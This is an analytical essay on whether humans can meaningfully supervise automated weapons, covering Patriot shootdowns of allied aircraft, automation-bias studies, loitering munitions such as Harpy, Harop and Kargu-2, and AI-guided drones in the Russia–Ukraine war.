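On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying near Karbala in one of two F/A-18s returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises the official findings. One Patriot battery identified White's aircraft as an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also reported a missile and judged itself to be the target. Each report made the other units more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched.

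Hawley describes the order differently. Radar interference had produced a false ballistic-missile track, and the tactical director at the command centre said, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted to prepare to fire, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired by itself. The interceptor then switched on its seeker to look for the nonexistent missile and found White's jet.

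The accounts also differ on blame. Central Command said that no disciplinary action was warranted, while Hawley says that an Army board recommended reprimanding the director for failing to abort the missile after launch. Both may be true, since the board only recommended a reprimand. The disagreement about the order matters more, because it determines whether several people deliberately decided to fire based on bad information, as Central Command's account implies, or nobody decided to fire at all, as Hawley's implies. Hawley had inside knowledge of the Army's investigation and explains the mechanism, which the official summary does not, but he was writing more than a decade later and had long argued against automatic mode.

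In either version, agreement between the batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed. If two radars each raise a false alarm on one track in a thousand, and their errors are independent, both will raise a false alarm on the same track once in a million tracks. If the same interference or software flaw affects both, this could happen as often as once in a thousand.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

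The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight certain successes and one probable. In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each enemy missile.

Two of Patriot's eleven engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. There were 41,000 sorties, so the rate per sortie was only one in 20,500. A supervisor who sees the symbol for a missile needs the rate per engagement, because he or she has to judge how often such alarms are wrong. When friendly aircraft greatly outnumber enemy missiles, even a tiny rate of misclassification makes a large share of the alarms false.

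The Defense Science Board blamed identification friend-or-foe (IFF) equipment that had already performed badly in exercises, and air-defence systems that did not share sensor data. It also criticised Patriot's largely automatic operating protocol, which suited heavy missile attacks but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft, and recommended giving operators more control.

### Working out the time to intervene

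An object 10 km away that flies straight at a battery at 300 metres per second arrives in 10,000/300 = 33.3 seconds. Suppose the radar and software take 6 seconds to track and classify it, the supervisor takes 3 seconds to notice and read the display, and an order to stop takes 3 seconds to reach the interceptor. That leaves 21.3 seconds for judgement. If the supervisor needs 10 seconds to judge, about 11 seconds remain.

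This overstates the time available, because the interceptor has to meet the object before it arrives. Suppose the interceptor averages 1,000 metres per second and the collision must happen at least 2 km away. The object reaches that line after 26.7 seconds, which is the latest safe moment for the collision. But if the software fires as soon as it has classified the object, the object is still 8.2 km away at launch. The two close at 1,300 metres per second and meet 6.3 seconds later, at 12.3 seconds.

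| | Software fires as late as it safely can | Software fires at once |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor meets the object | 26.7 s | 12.3 s |
| Less detection and classification | 6 s | 6 s |
| Less display | 3 s | 3 s |
| Less delay in the order to stop | 3 s | 3 s |
| Time left for judgement | 14.7 s | 0.3 s |

The delays are illustrative, but they show how much the firing rule matters. In both columns a supervisor watches a screen and has a working abort button, but in the second the button is useless because nobody can evaluate a radar track in a third of a second. However, a battery that waits to fire has no time for a second shot if the first one misses.

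Operators need more than time to exercise a meaningful veto. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, which should have been enough, but almost everything they knew came from the system they were supposed to check. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, the director had authority over the launchers but did not know, or forgot, that "ready" meant "fire".

Habit can also make a veto meaningless. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a radiation-therapy machine that often stopped and displayed an obscure error message with a prompt to press P to proceed. Operators did so dozens or hundreds of times a day, and one of them unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses.

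US law had required human control over some missile defences since the 1980s, but Hawley says that in practice developers and users took "positive human control" to mean little more than having someone sitting at the console. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability warrants. It can produce errors of commission, where a person follows bad advice, and errors of omission, where a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that the machine performs better than a person.

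In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China, Russia and Japan, a task similar to the Patriot crews': deciding whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and either 10 or 7 seconds for each picture. In most rounds, they then received advice from a supposed human analyst or AI algorithm, which was right or wrong at random. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

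Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people with a little knowledge of AI overestimate how well they understand it. People who did badly during practice also switched more often than those who did well.

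However, switching answers is not necessarily a mistake. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The study is therefore better evidence of who relies on a machine than of how often that reliance leads to error.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, came closer to measuring error. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer because of that advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. Both percentages are shares of all those rounds, including ones in which the advice was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated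 that when the advice was wrong, cadets had an 8.3% chance of following it, compared with 18.2% for the public.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure seems inflated. It covers about as many rounds as there were easy rounds with AI advice in total, so it apparently includes people who already had the right answer and had no reason to switch.

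### Whether training and stricter settings can restore supervision

The cadets' results support the view that automation bias comes from poor preparation rather than a fixed human weakness. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as thoroughly tested, while the description made little difference to the young civilians. But the study did not randomly assign anyone to training. The cadets knew more about AI, took the survey three years later, and got 77% correct in practice against 52%. The gap in automation bias remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and AI background, though other differences between the groups may explain it. Attention to a machine's reputation also helps only when the reputation is accurate, and the Army had told its Patriot crews to trust the system.

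Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. After a long run of correct alarms, a supervisor sees little reason to keep checking. Hawley therefore wants crews to practise on "tough cases" in which the system is wrong, and to learn from experience when to trust it. Before 2003, crews mostly practised set drills.

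After the shootdowns, the Army added oversight to engagement decisions, put similar incidents into its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The warning would give the pilot a chance to correct a fault that no Patriot operator could see. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that Patriot training was still too short, that the Army moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient, and that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

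The strictest change came after the F/A-18 shootdown, when the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Patriot units shot down no more friendly aircraft in that war, but they also fired no more missiles. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for units to request approval, so Hawley thinks the order took Patriot out of the war and that it was lucky Iraq had no more missiles to fire. Hawley does not oppose automatic fire, since a supervisor who insists on checking each target in a mass ballistic-missile attack could let some through. This suggests making automatic fire the default for ballistic missiles and human approval the default for anything that could be an aircraft. That rule would not have given the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado better information, nor would it have helped White, whose jet was hit by an interceptor fired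 at a false ballistic-missile track.

Displays can also help or harm. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, finds that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. After comparing Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, the paper concludes that doctrine and training can create automation bias, and that efforts to reduce it can work but don't rule out accidents.

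More human control does not guarantee correct identification either, so supervised automation should be compared with the actual record of human judgement rather than with perfect judgement. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew overrode the ship's system, which had correctly identified the plane as civilian. In 2003 an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. In March 2026 a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was suspected of shooting down American F-15Es, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*.

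### Defences against drones

Many attack drones are much slower than missiles, so the supervisor often has more time to decide. A drone flying at 50 metres per second takes 160 seconds to close from 10 km to 2 km. With the same 12 seconds of delays, the supervisor has 148 seconds for judgement, easily enough to approve or refuse a shot. If the radar first picks up a small drone at 3 km, the supervisor has only eight seconds. If twenty drones arrive together from 10 km, the supervisor has about seven seconds for each, the shorter of the two limits in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment. A defence might therefore keep a human in the loop for a single intruder but need automatic fire against a swarm, for the same reason that fan-out collapses when many drones need attention at once.

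Some of the new defences are drones themselves. Steckler shows the AS3 interceptor of Merops, an "AI-powered" anti-drone system, at a NATO live-fire demonstration in Poland in November 2025. The term "AI-powered" doesn't specify whether an operator approves each interception, can veto it, or only launches the interceptor. A buyer would need to know this, and how many seconds there are between the warning and the last moment to abort. The US policy exemption for supervised defensive weapons relies on the supervisor, which makes those seconds more important.

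*Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes a Pentagon memo of 28 September 2026 on speeding up counter-drone work at military bases, critical infrastructure and other sites in the United States. Officials must treat delay in handling counter-drone requests as an operational risk, and the goal is to cut approval times for tested systems from months to days or weeks. The measures concern radio spectrum, software approvals and safety reviews, not the operator's power to stop a shot. Speed is reasonable because drones are already intruding on bases, but almost every drone over American soil is harmless, so the false-alarm problem is more severe than it was in 2003, and hurried reviewers are less likely to notice classification criteria that are too broad.

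The problem extends to software that only recommends targets. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which twenty people using the Pentagon's Maven targeting system matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than two thousand from the 2003 Iraq war. If the workload was also comparable, each person is responsible for about a hundred times as much of it. At a congressional human-rights hearing on 16 September 2026, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn questioned whether someone supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene in time. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she told lawmakers (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She added that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system. The Tornado crew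 had time to challenge it but lacked the information they needed to do so.

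## Harpy, Harop and Kargu-2: loitering munitions with and without a supervisor

Unlike a Patriot battery, which stays in place and fires at whatever comes towards it, a loitering munition flies over an area, searches for a target and destroys itself in striking it. The people who launch it often do not know what it will hit, or exactly where and when. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) sells two that handle this uncertainty differently. Harpy attacks radars without needing approval after launch, while Harop sends video to an operator who picks the target and can call off the attack.

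### From launch to strike

Harpy dates from the 1980s and 1990s, when Israel wanted a way to destroy increasingly sophisticated air defences. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, describe how it works. Before launch, the crew chooses a search area and the radar frequencies to look for. Harpy flies there on a preset route or by satellite navigation and circles. It can stay in the air for nine hours. When its receiver picks up a matching signal, Harpy homes in on it and dives. If the radar falls silent, Harpy can break off and resume circling.

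IAI calls Harpy "fully autonomous" in its sales brochure, *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025), and says on its website that a crew can launch the weapon without prior intelligence on the target's location. However, IAI developed a radio link for Harpy in the early 2000s that let an operator designate targets remotely, and Bode and Watts could not verify which mode armies use.

Harop, which IAI unveiled in 2009, also flies itself to a holding area and has the same endurance, but it carries daylight and infrared cameras and a two-way radio link. The operator sends it towards a target area, selects a target in the video and orders the attack. Harop then tracks the target and dives on it by itself. IAI (2017) described a control shelter from which the operator can engage or abort in real time.

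| Stage | Harpy | Harop |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Crew sets the search area and radar frequencies | Crew sets the holding area |
| Flight and circling | Software flies it | Software flies it; operator can redirect it |
| Choice of target | Software matches a radar signal | Operator selects from video |
| Approval to attack | None after launch | Operator gives it |
| Dive | Software can break off if the signal stops | Operator can abort |

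A person is therefore in the loop for Harop's choice of target and on the loop for its dive. *Armed uninhabited aerial vehicles and the challenges of autonomy* (Barrie, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) lists Harop's top speed as 416 km/h, or about 116 metres a second. At that speed, an attack that starts 2 km away lasts 17 seconds. If an ambulance enters the picture during the dive, the operator must notice it, recognise it and get an order through within that time.

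The abort order also needs a working radio link. In *HAROP Long Range Loitering Munition* (2025), IAI advertises immunity to jamming of satellite navigation. That protects Harop's ability to determine its position, but the video and the abort order travel on a different radio channel, which an enemy can jam separately.

### Whether the launch decision counts as control

Scharre, quoted by Bode and Watts, observes that the person who launches Harpy decides to destroy any enemy radars within a general area and period, while Harpy selects the particular radar. At least the version without a radio link is fully autonomous after launch by any sensible definition. It is harder to say whether the decision before launch gives people enough control to make up for having none afterwards.

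Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, argued in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that commanders can meet their legal duties through this kind of decision, by confining an unsupervised weapon to places where they expect no civilians and have taken every feasible precaution to keep civilians out. Bode and Watts cite an opposing argument from the campaign group Article 36 that a larger area and a longer flight make the outcome less predictable and so reduce human control. Both positions still make control depend on the limits that the crew sets.

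A rough model shows how much the limits on search area and time matter. Suppose that signals that match Harpy's settings but come from something it must not hit appear at random at a rate of r per square kilometre per hour. In an area of A square kilometres over T hours, the expected number is r × A × T, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−rAT). Let r be 0.0001, or one such signal every ten hours in 1,000 square kilometres. If Harpy searches a square 10 km on a side for half an hour, the chance is 0.5%. If it searches a square 50 km on a side for nine hours, the chance is 89%. The chance of a wrongful strike is lower, because Harpy can strike only once and may find an enemy radar first. The crew makes a single decision in each case but has far less control over the outcome in the second.

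The type of target affects r. Radar is a fairly good sign of a military target, though airports and merchant ships use it too. In a Verge article reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the analyst Zachary Kallenborn points out that a child walking down the street will not have a high-powered radar in a backpack. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed treaty limits on target type, area and duration.

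### A hospital and a neutral warship

Suppose the enemy parks a mobile air-defence radar beside a hospital. The radar is still a military target, but the attacker must weigh the harm to patients against the military gain, and may have to hold off. Harpy's receiver detects the radar's signal but cannot detect the hospital. The crew can exclude known hospitals from the search area, but nine hours after launch, a field hospital may have moved in. Commanders have a duty to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, but they cannot do so if they have no way to communicate with the weapon.

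A Harop operator has a reasonable chance of passing this test, because a hospital may be visible on video. The operator could circle, ask for advice, choose a different angle or leave the radar alone.

Barrie and colleagues reserve the term "autonomous weapon" for weapons that can, among other things, abort an attack if it would cause disproportionate civilian casualties. Harpy cannot judge that, so it falls outside their definition. A ban that used this definition would still allow Harpy, even though it would prohibit more discriminating weapons.

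Suppose a neutral country's warship enters the search area and switches on a radar of the same model as the enemy's. This time the target itself is unlawful. Harpy can at best recognise the type of radar, and countries on different sides often buy the same equipment. The neutral crew could save itself by switching the radar off, but only if it knew Harpy was there. It may also have good reason to switch it on. In 2020 Azerbaijan sent old An-2 aircraft towards Armenian positions as decoys, after their crews had parachuted out, to make Armenian air defences reveal themselves (Barrie and colleagues). A neutral radar operator who saw an unidentified aircraft approaching might respond by switching on the radar.

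Harop's camera is less helpful for identifying who owns a radar. Video may show a warship's flag, but a radar truck near a border looks much the same whoever owns it. The operator would need information from another source, as did the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, but would have more time to get it because a Harop with fuel left can keep circling while headquarters finds out whose radar it is.

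The crew therefore exercises real control by launching Harpy if it can account for everything that might transmit on those frequencies in that area for the whole flight. That might be possible for half an hour over an empty desert, but not for nine hours over a coast with neutral shipping, where the crew would be accepting a risk it could not estimate well or reduce later.

Nasu asks why a munition that selects its targets should be less humane than long-range artillery, which hits everyone in an area. The argument is strong if both weapons would land in the same place. But a gunner chooses where the shells will fall and can check what is there, while Harpy's crew chooses only the area where it may strike.

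### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known allegation that a loitering munition hunted people on its own rests on one paragraph of a 548-page UN report from 2021 by a panel of experts on Libya. The panel described how the UN-backed government, with Turkish support, drove back Khalifa Haftar's forces in 2020. It wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating troops, and that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

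The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter made by the Turkish company STM. It has a range of 10 km and can fly for about half an hour. Unlike Harpy, it uses a camera and image-recognition software, and Nasu describes it as designed to attack people. The paragraph drew little notice for two months, then led to headlines such as Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021).

The panel did not establish that this had happened. It wrote "or", so it is unclear which kind of weapon hit which convoy. A munition programmed to work without a radio link may still have had one, with an operator watching. The panel gave no date for any Kargu-2 strike, although press accounts put the attack in March 2020. The panel's table of embargo violations lists the Kargu-2 as identified in Libya on 27 May, though the weapon may have arrived earlier. The table also lists a Harpy, identified seven weeks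 before the Kargu-2.

The panel also did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. The Verge reported that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from the attacks, but the panel used those words about Pantsir air-defence systems.

Analysts interpreted the paragraph differently. Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" that the Kargu-2 had used machine learning to attack, and wrote that a confirmed case would open "a new chapter in autonomous weapons". Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that a Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, "but we don't necessarily know if it was". He added that casualties were hard to attribute to any one weapon because the battle involved howitzers and long-range missiles. Other experts saw little new in the story, since Harpy had been attacking without supervision for decades. McDonald's caution about what happened seems right, and Kallenborn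 is right that software that classifies people raises a different problem from a receiver that detects radar.

STM denied the allegation. Its chief executive at the time, Hakan Güleryüz, said the drone could not select a target and attack unless an operator pressed the button. Before the panel's findings became public, STM had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes". Afterwards it said the drone used autonomy only for navigation and the operator carried out the strike. Bode and Watts think STM probably changed its wording rather than the drone. That is plausible, but the older advertising is weaker evidence of autonomous targeting than it seems. A 2018 video promised "fire-and-forget through entry of the target coordinates", and an operator who enters coordinates has already chosen the target.

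A commander can limit a Kargu-2's search area to exclude civilians, but enemy soldiers may still surrender inside it, a problem that does not arise with Harpy. International law forbids attacks on soldiers who are surrendering, or whom wounds or sickness have left defenceless, and the panel described troops in retreat. Nasu suggests that software might detect a soldier dropping a weapon, but it could miss someone who is unconscious or too badly hurt to let go of a rifle. Using the weapon knowing that it cannot spare such people may amount to an illegal order to give no quarter.

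### One airframe, several ways to run it

"The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually," Kallenborn told The Verge. The difference may be a software setting. An official at AeroVironment, which makes the American Switchblade munition, said that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today" (Bode and Watts). In *Off the Leash*, a study for the campaign group Drone Wars UK, Burt (2018) warned that manufacturers could "bolt on" autonomous features to existing drones one at a time.

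Loitering munitions such as IAI's Mini Harpy, announced in 2019, are hard to classify because one airframe carries the sensors to operate with or without a human supervisor. According to Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition*, it combines Harpy's ability to lock on to radars with Harop's camera guidance and human operator.

Mini Harpy may soon be made in the United States. The OECD's *Palladyne AI and IAI Partner to Produce AI-Enabled Loitering Munitions* (2026) reports a partnership to make and market Harpy, Harop and Mini Harpy for the US Department of Defense. The entry's AI-generated summary says all three can identify and engage targets independently, which omits the difference between Harpy and Harop that is central to IAI's own marketing.

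Loitering weapons that search a wide area and attack by themselves used to be rare. Writing for the think tank CNAS in 2014, Scharre counted Harpy as the only one in use. Michael Horowitz, in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, says that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. Both can be true if most of those weapons are defences such as Phalanx, which do not roam.

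Bode and Watts examined 24 loitering munitions in 2023 and found that makers advertised most of them as having a human in the loop, though some seemed to have a latent ability to strike without one. Fourteen of the 24 could target people. Some makers have since made bolder claims. The Turkish company Baykar promotes its Kemankes munition as able to find, identify and attack targets on its own. Other claims are ambiguous. The Polish company WB Group, for example, offers a "fully autonomous attack mode" for "selected targets", which may mean only that the munition steers itself to a target a person has already picked (terminal guidance).

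### Wrecks, logs and inspections

Investigators who recover a wreck can learn what the weapon was able to do. If it had no radio receiver, nobody could have stopped the attack. A receiver shows only that somebody might have been supervising. A memory chip, if it survived the explosion, might show whether the link was working and whether the software waited for approval.

A better record would be at the ground station. An army could log the video, link status and each command, with timestamps, and deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of the file with an outside body straight after the flight, so that any later alteration could be detected. But the fingerprint cannot prove that the original log was accurate, since the station could record an approval that the munition never needed. A missing log may also have an innocent explanation, such as a shell hitting the control post. Logs are therefore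 more useful to an army that wants to prove it supervised a strike than to an investigator who suspects it did not.

Inspectors could instead test the munition before use to see whether it will attack without an approval signal. Their findings would apply only to the software they tested, and a technician could load another version the next day. Armies would also resist handing over targeting code, because an enemy who understood it could learn to fool it. Bode and Watts more modestly ask states to publish more about how operators control these weapons and what training they receive. This would help, but outsiders can conclude little from a description that the maker can revise, as STM's change of wording shows.

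Engineers could also build the requirement into the hardware, with a circuit that arms the warhead only after it receives a coded radio signal from the operator. A software update could not remove such a circuit, and inspectors could look for it in a sample of the stockpile. But jamming would make the weapon useless, and jamming is one of the main reasons armies want munitions that can attack without an operator.

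## Ukraine's drones and the loss of the radio link

Russia and Ukraine both jam radio signals along the front, and most of their small attack drones need a radio signal to work. The typical one is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a cheap quadcopter that a pilot steers into the target by watching video from its camera. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), about nine in ten strikes with exploding drones fail because of jamming or because the target is out of radio range.

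A drone that can finish an attack by itself avoids much of this problem. Finishing an attack is a smaller task than choosing a target, and most AI-guided drones in this war steer themselves to a target that a pilot has chosen. A few, many of them experimental, also choose the target. Ukrainians often call both kinds "autonomous" and sometimes use the word for any drone, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS that draws on dozens of interviews with officers and manufacturers.

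### Why the link fails near the target

Russian units place portable jammers around valuable equipment that block signals within about 200 to 300 metres. Hills and buildings can also cut off a drone from its pilot. Ukraine's jammers interfere with its own drones too, according to Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces. Even when the link works, the signal can lag by two to three seconds (CSIS). A truck driving at 60 km/h covers 33 to 50 metres in that time.

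The final approach is the worst time for supervision to fail. For most of the flight, the pilot has a good link and little to decide. The camera shows what the target is and who is standing next to it only in the last few hundred metres, where the jammers are.

### Guidance after a person chooses

Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone over the last part of its flight. CSIS describes VGI-9, one of the most widely used systems. The pilot flies to the area, searches the video, confirms a target by eye and switches on the target lock. The software then tracks the marked object in the image and steers towards it. The pilot can make small corrections while the radio link lasts, and if the link fails, the software keeps steering towards the target.

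Suppose the pilot locks on from 1 km away, the drone flies at 25 metres per second, and a jammer blocks the last 250 metres. The attack takes 40 seconds. The pilot can intervene for the first 30 seconds, minus the signal delay. Nobody can intervene in the last ten seconds, when the drone is fully autonomous. By then it only has to reach the object the pilot locked onto 30 seconds before the link was lost.

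Other software finds and selects the particular object to hit after the people who launch the drone set an area or a type of target.

| Arrangement | Who picks the target | Who steers at the end | Effect of jamming the control link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio piloting | Pilot | Pilot | Attack usually fails |
| Fibre-optic cable | Pilot | Pilot | None, unless radio carries part of the link |
| Terminal guidance | Pilot | Software | Drone continues to the marked target |
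| Machine selection | Software, within limits set before launch | Software | None |

Some products fall between the last two rows. Their software searches the picture and draws a box around anything it recognises as a target, which the pilot then accepts or rejects. In Radio Svoboda's report *Found It, Hit It* (October 2026), one user was delighted that the software could detect and mark a target a kilometre away that a person might not see at all. A pilot who approves a box around something they cannot make out still makes the decision but leaves the orienting to the machine, as the Patriot crew did with the Tornado.

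A drone sold as having terminal guidance may also choose its own target during an attack. If a tank drives behind trees and the software loses it, designers can program the drone to continue to the last known position, give up, or look for the tank again. A drone that looks again may find a similar vehicle and attack it, though no person chose that vehicle.

### What the hit rates measure

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of strikes that reach their target from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. That would cut the average number of drones needed per hit from 5–10 to fewer than two, which is consistent with the report's other estimate that one or two drones can now do what used to take eight or nine.

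These numbers come from interviews with people from several military organisations and companies, who agreed on them, though some of the companies sell the software. CSIS puts the success rate of most cheap FPV missions at 10–15%, and that of very skilled pilots at 30–50%. Guidance would therefore make a novice about five times as effective, but a skilled pilot perhaps only twice as effective. In 2024 an unnamed Ukrainian official gave Reuters the same 30–50% for manually controlled drones in general, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. A hit means that the drone arrived within a "reasonable" radius of the target, which may not be enough to destroy a tank.

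Ukraine's defence ministry provides more recent evidence in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, which describes a test it ran in 2026 with Brave1, the state's defence-technology programme. Each drone had to fly 2 km, acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Six of seven companies passed, according to the OECD's *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations* (2026). Passing shows that the software can follow and hit a vehicle, but not that it can tell an enemy vehicle from an ambulance.

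The ministry also says that the number of successful strikes with AI guidance increased tenfold between the start of the year and the test. The army could get the same increase by launching ten times as many guided drones with the same hit rate.

Still, guidance clearly helps. A pilot called Mex told Reuters, in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), that his unit could not have hit an apparent Russian tank 20 km away without it. But the large improvement that CSIS reports came from systems in which a person usually confirmed the target, so it supports letting software steer the drone but is weak evidence about the benefit of letting software choose the target.

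### Known failures

Both armies use inflatable tanks and fake artillery as decoys. CSIS says AI can spot decoys that fool people, but also lists decoys among the causes of its errors, and developers must keep retraining their software as the decoys change. Fog, rain, snow and darkness reduce what ordinary cameras can see. A Ukrainian soldier called Bohdan, whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and did badly with vehicles on uneven ground. Manufacturers say their systems can hit vehicles moving at 64 or even 80 km/h, so results probably depend on terrain as well as speed.

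Targeting errors can waste a drone on a decoy or kill the wrong person. In GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, an interviewee describes software that classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but those involved concluded that they could not delegate such decisions to a machine. The interviewee describes human confirmation as a safety measure more than an ethical one.

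Such errors may become harder to avoid as people adapt to the drones. AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* reports that troops disguise themselves in civilian clothes to escape detection, and that targeting systems struggle to tell combatants from everyone else. Software that learned to treat people in civilian clothes as possible soldiers would endanger civilians. A human watching the same video would also struggle to tell them apart, but may be able to wait to see whether the person picks up a weapon.

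### Keeping the pilot connected by cable

A fibre-optic drone unreels a thin glass cable as it flies. The cable carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone, so radio jamming has no effect on it and hills do not cut the signal. The pilot sees video until impact and can turn the drone away at the last second.

Russia adopted fibre-optic control on a large scale, while Ukrainian companies concentrated on terminal guidance. Vitaliy Goncharuk, former chair of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, told Euromaidan Press that fibre had proved far more effective than terminal guidance. He was judging an earlier generation of guidance software, and Trench Art credits AI with largely solving the jamming problem since then. Russian developers have meanwhile put fibre into cheaper drones, and reportedly use some fibre-optic drones as radio repeaters for others, which extends their reach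 to as much as 60 km, according to the Institute for the Study of War. An enemy can still jam the radio part of such a connection.

The drone must carry the spool of cable, the cable can snag or break, and its length limits the drone's range. Cable also does not increase fan-out, because each pilot still flies only one drone. But wherever a cable can reach, an army can keep a person in control despite jamming. The pressure to remove that person comes from jamming combined with long distances or too few pilots.

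### What the two sides use in 2026

Usually, an operator chooses the target, and machine vision then locks on and guides the drone to it. Until recently, machine vision was widely used only in this way, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation. Trench Art dates its large-scale use to 2025 in Ukrainian short-range drones and to 2026 in fixed-wing "middle strike" drones. The defence ministry says that the destruction of Russian equipment and supply routes well behind the front has quadrupled in a few months, and partly credits AI (RBC-Ukraine, *AI drones behind severing of key Crimea supply routes, says Defense Ministry*, 2026).

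Ukraine also uses AI in interceptor drones. One shot down a Shahed, a long-range attack drone of Iranian design, with 95% of the work between launch and impact automated (Euromaidan Press, *One click from operator*). The headline's "one click from operator" is more informative than the percentage, because if that click approves the attack, a human is in the loop even if they do little else.

Both countries have also tested drones that select their own targets. The Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that ten quadcopters searched for and attacked Russian positions near Bakhmut in 2024 with no connection to an operator. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. People who later flew other drones over the area found that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*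 notes that his statements are the only evidence for these deaths, and Kyiv has not confirmed the test. In a later, more official admission, Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently (Meduza).

Russia appears to have gone further. In October 2025 Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U, a strike drone that identifies and selects its own targets, according to Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*. Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, said that in May 2026 Russia used V2Us against petrol stations in Kharkiv (Gwara Media, *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says*, 2026).

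The best-documented case is an attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing type, flying in a group of about six. Ukrainian investigators said that the drones transmitted no radio signals and had no antenna for contact with an operator. Each had a camera and a small commercial computer. The computer in the drone that struck was unencrypted, so investigators could see the terrain images it used to navigate and code that showed what kinds of target it would recognise. They believe that an operator set the petrol station as the destination and left the drone to choose a target there, such as a propane tank (Meduza).

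This is much stronger evidence than the UN panel had about the Kargu-2 in Libya. The missing antenna shows that nobody could have stopped the attack, and the code is evidence that software made the final choice. But both findings come from one side in the war. The Times's reporters photographed the computers in two other wrecks, though the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in their article.

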